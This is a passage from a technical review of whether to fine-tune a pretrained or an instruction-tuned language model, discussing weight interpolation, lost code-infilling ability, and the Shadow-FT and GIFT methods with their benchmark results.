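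- **Length of training.** The ability to adapt fell during the first 50,000 steps and then rose again as training continued, so stopping early would not have helped.

The quality of the instruction data may explain much of the disagreement with Longpre and colleagues. When they trained the 3-billion-parameter T5 on Super-Natural Instructions, it scored 35.6% on MMLU without worked examples, compared with 50.3% after training on the full Flan mixture. A model trained on the weaker collection may also be a worse starting point for fine-tuning. Longpre and colleagues also mostly had far more data per task and did not limit training to 40 examples and a LoRA adapter. Mueller and colleagues tested only one small model family and one instruction dataset, so their result is a reason to try T5 on an unfamiliar task, but not to expect it to outperform the instruction-tuned model.

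### What instruction tuning itself can cost

Other researchers have compared pretrained and instruction-tuned models without any task fine-tuning. Any loss they find comes from instruction tuning, or from the preference training that often accompanies it in newer models. This loss is separate from what the model forgets when a developer later fine-tunes it on one task.

İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, weakened the instruction tuning of 18 released models by mixing their weights with those of their pretrained versions:

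$$
W_\lambda = W_B+\lambda\,(W_I-W_B)
$$

Here $W_B$ and $W_I$ are the weights of the pretrained and instruction-tuned models. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the first and $\lambda=1$ the second. The researchers tried nine values of $\lambda$ on 21 language datasets, with worked examples in the prompts. They also measured how often a judge model preferred each model's answers to open-ended requests over those of GPT-4. These are some of the average scores on the 21 datasets, with the change in win rate between the instruction-tuned model and the best mixture:

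| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Best mixture | $\lambda$ | Win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 | −16.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | −15.8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 0.75 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.9 |

The best value of $\lambda$ was below 1 for all 18 models, and in nine of the 18 pairs the pretrained model beat its instruction-tuned version. The gains are modest, and choosing the best of nine mixtures on the test itself makes them look slightly larger than they are. İrsoy and colleagues note that instruction-tuned models tend to write long, conversational answers, which are hard to score on tasks that need a short one. Some of the apparent loss from instruction tuning may therefore be a matter of style. Wordiness can't fully explain it, though, because the researchers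 scored many of the multiple-choice tests by ranking the permitted answers by probability.

Programming models show a clearer trade-off. During pretraining, many of them learn infilling, which means writing the missing piece of a program from the code before and after it. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, compared seven pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on three tests of infilling. They also gave the models two tests of completion, where a written description accompanies the unfinished code. The table shows scores for three of the seven pairs, from pretrained to instruction-tuned:

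| Test | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | DeepSeek-Coder 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infilling: HumanEval | 71.0 → 61.9 | 73.0 → 70.3 | 68.0 → 70.6 |
| Infilling: SAFIM | 48.0 → 46.4 | 69.7 → 57.4 | 64.3 → 11.0 |
| Infilling: ClassEval | 79.9 → 74.9 | 84.2 → 80.1 | 79.9 → 79.5 |
| Completion: BigCodeBench | 39.7 → 46.5 | 54.6 → 59.9 | 47.0 → 49.4 |
| Completion: ClassEval | 35.9 → 58.3 | 54.8 → 59.6 | 56.6 → 60.4 |

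The instruction-tuned versions did worse in 18 of the 21 infilling comparisons and better in all 14 completion comparisons. Chang and colleagues also instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B themselves, on public data. The model generally got worse at infilling as it got better at following instructions, which supports the view that instruction tuning causes the decline.

The largest drops are less reliable. DeepSeek-Coder 33B's sharp drop on SAFIM is probably a problem of output format, since the same model hardly changed on ClassEval and improved on HumanEval. The results for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B are inconsistent. Its summary score on HumanEval infilling falls from 67.8 to 47.0 after instruction tuning, but in the question-by-question counts, the instruction-tuned version solves 44 more problems than the pretrained one.

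These comparisons suggest that a developer building an infilling tool should also consider the pretrained model. They don't show which model is better to fine-tune, because further training might quickly restore a lost skill.

### Learning on one model and adding the result to the other

A compromise is to fine-tune the pretrained model and then add the resulting change in weights to the instruction-tuned one:

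$$
W_{\text{new}}=W_I+\big(\text{Tune}(W_B)-W_B\big)
$$

Wu and colleagues call this Shadow-FT. It takes no more compute than ordinary fine-tuning, and with LoRA a developer can train the adapter on the pretrained model and attach it to the instruction-tuned one.

The same sum appeared earlier in a different order. In 2023, Shih-Cheng Huang and colleagues trained the pretrained Llama 2 on Traditional Chinese text and then added a "chat vector", the difference $W_I-W_B$. Since

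$$
\text{Tune}(W_B)+(W_I-W_B)=W_I+\big(\text{Tune}(W_B)-W_B\big),
$$

the two methods give identical weights if the training is the same. Huang and colleagues used the sum to give a newly trained model the ability to chat, whereas Wu and colleagues use it to protect an instruction-tuned model from direct fine-tuning.

An example with two weights shows why this might work. Let $w_1$ represent skill at the target task and $w_2$ the style of answer that instruction tuning taught. The pretrained model is at (0, 0) and the instruction-tuned model at (0, 1). The training data demonstrate the skill in a plain style, so their loss is

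$$
L=\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1-1)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}w_2^2
$$

Suppose each model is a point (skill, style), with the pretrained model at (0, 0) and the instruction-tuned model at (0, 1). Fine-tuning either one moves it to (1, 0), so the instruction-tuned model learns the skill but loses its style. The pretrained model has no such style to lose, so it changes only by (1, 0). Adding that change to the instruction-tuned model gives (1, 1), with both the skill and the style.

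Wu and colleagues measured a larger initial gradient in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B, which is consistent with this explanation, since part of the update may have been undoing earlier training. They also argue that the method works because the two models' weights are so similar, differing by about 1.6% for Llama 3.1 8B by their measure. The similarity is weaker evidence, because that 1.6% contains everything that instruction tuning taught.

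The example also suggests two ways the method could fail. First, instruction tuning may already have taught the model most of the skill. The model would then start at (0.8, 1), and adding the same change would take it to (1.8, 1), increasing its error in the skill from 0.2 to 0.8. Second, the pretrained model may learn an unwanted habit along with the skill, such as mT5's true/false answers, and the update could pass it on.

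### Results of combining the two

Wu and colleagues tested Shadow-FT with the general instruction data that had made several models worse. Qwen3-4B averaged 69.4 with Shadow-FT, 68.0 untouched and 65.7 after direct fine-tuning. Shadow-FT beat the untouched model in all 13 cases, by 0.5 to 3.5 points, and beat direct fine-tuning in 11. It also beat the untouched model in five of their six programming and mathematics experiments, by about a point on average.

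They also provide a rare comparison of both starts in a newer model. They trained the two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on 1,000 medical reasoning examples and averaged the scores on five medical tests:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 29.5 | 30.1 |
| Instruction-tuned, trained directly | 32.2 | 31.4 |
| Instruction-tuned, with the pretrained model's update | 32.2 | 34.9 |

After fine-tuning, the pretrained model scored lower on average than the instruction-tuned one but higher on three of the five tests. Its average was lower mainly because of MMLU-Pro, on which it scored only 13% even before fine-tuning. Many of the scores are close to what guessing would produce, so the comparison is inconclusive.

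Ruan and colleagues found that Shadow-FT can also make a model worse. With their mathematics data, it lowered the average mathematics score of each of the six Qwen2.5 sizes they tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, by 2 to 9 points. It slightly raised the scores of two Llama models and DeepSeek-Math. Qwen2.5 was already much better at mathematics than the other models of similar size, so the data was less likely to improve its score and more likely to lower it.

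Their own method, GIFT, lets the instruction-tuned model influence what the pretrained one learns. The instruction-tuned model first reads each training answer, and the probability it gives to each token becomes that token's weight in the loss:

$$
L_{\text{GIFT}}=-\sum_t q_t\,\log p_{B}\left(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}\right),\qquad q_t=p_I\left(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}\right)
$$

Here $p_B$ is the model in training, which starts as the pretrained model, and $p_I$ is the fixed instruction-tuned one. A token that the instruction-tuned model considers unlikely, perhaps because it would have phrased the step differently, then has little effect on training. Calculating the weights for 2,000 examples took about two minutes on one GPU. These are the average scores in percent:

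| Model and subject | Untouched | Direct fine-tuning | Shadow-FT | GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 16.8 | 8.9 | 18.0 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 16.5 | 8.4 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 41.3 | 21.2 | 38.0 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, mathematics | 16.8 | 12.2 | 17.4 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 62.6 | 57.3 | 65.1 | 68.8 |

GIFT also beat the untouched model at all six sizes of Qwen2.5. When Ruan and colleagues took the token weights from the pretrained model instead, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.0%, about the same as the untouched model, so it seems to matter that the weights come from the instruction-tuned model. But this ablation doesn't test fine-tuning the instruction-tuned model directly with the same token weights, so some of GIFT's advantage might come from the weights alone, without any transfer between models.

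GIFT's weighting could also be a drawback when the target data contain new facts. A model may assign a token a low probability because it hasn't learned the fact, and GIFT would then give the least weight to what the model most needs to learn. The medical results show that this isn't always a serious problem, though those tests may depend largely on facts the model had already learned.

Both methods largely preserved general ability. After mathematics training with GIFT, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B each scored 0.9 points higher on following checkable instructions, and their MMLU scores barely changed. With Shadow-FT, no score on these tests fell by more than 0.2 points.

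Both methods require the matching pretrained model, which some developers don't release. Wu and colleagues give Qwen3-32B as an example. The two models must also have the same architecture, and the instruction-tuned one should have been trained from that exact pretrained checkpoint. For Flan-T5, that checkpoint is the LM-adapted T5 of the same size. Google has released all the weights needed, but none of these experiments used an encoder-decoder model, so it is unknown whether the methods work for Flan-T5.

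### Choosing a start

If the model must handle other requests after training, the evidence favours starting from the instruction-tuned model. A pretrained model has little ability to follow instructions, and training it on one task won't teach it to. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, BLOOMZ and Alpaca both performed better after training than their pretrained versions, but BLOOMZ's advantage was small, so rehearsal or another protective method is still necessary.

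If only the target task matters, its similarity to the instruction data is probably the best guide to which model to start from. For a familiar kind of task, such as entailment or question answering, Flan-T5 is the better starting point whether the dataset is small or large. With very little data, it may be good enough without fine-tuning. For an unfamiliar task with a few dozen examples, Mueller and colleagues' results favour the pretrained model, though only for one small T5 and a weaker set of instructions. No experiment here compares the two models on a large dataset for a task unlike anything in the Flan collection. The models are small enough that one can train both and keep whichever does better on validation data.

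Direct fine-tuning is more likely to make a newer instruction-tuned model worse if the model is already good at the target task. GIFT has the best results in that situation, but they come from a single research group. Shadow-FT is simpler and worth trying where the pretrained model is available, as long as the developer tests the result against the original instruction-tuned model.
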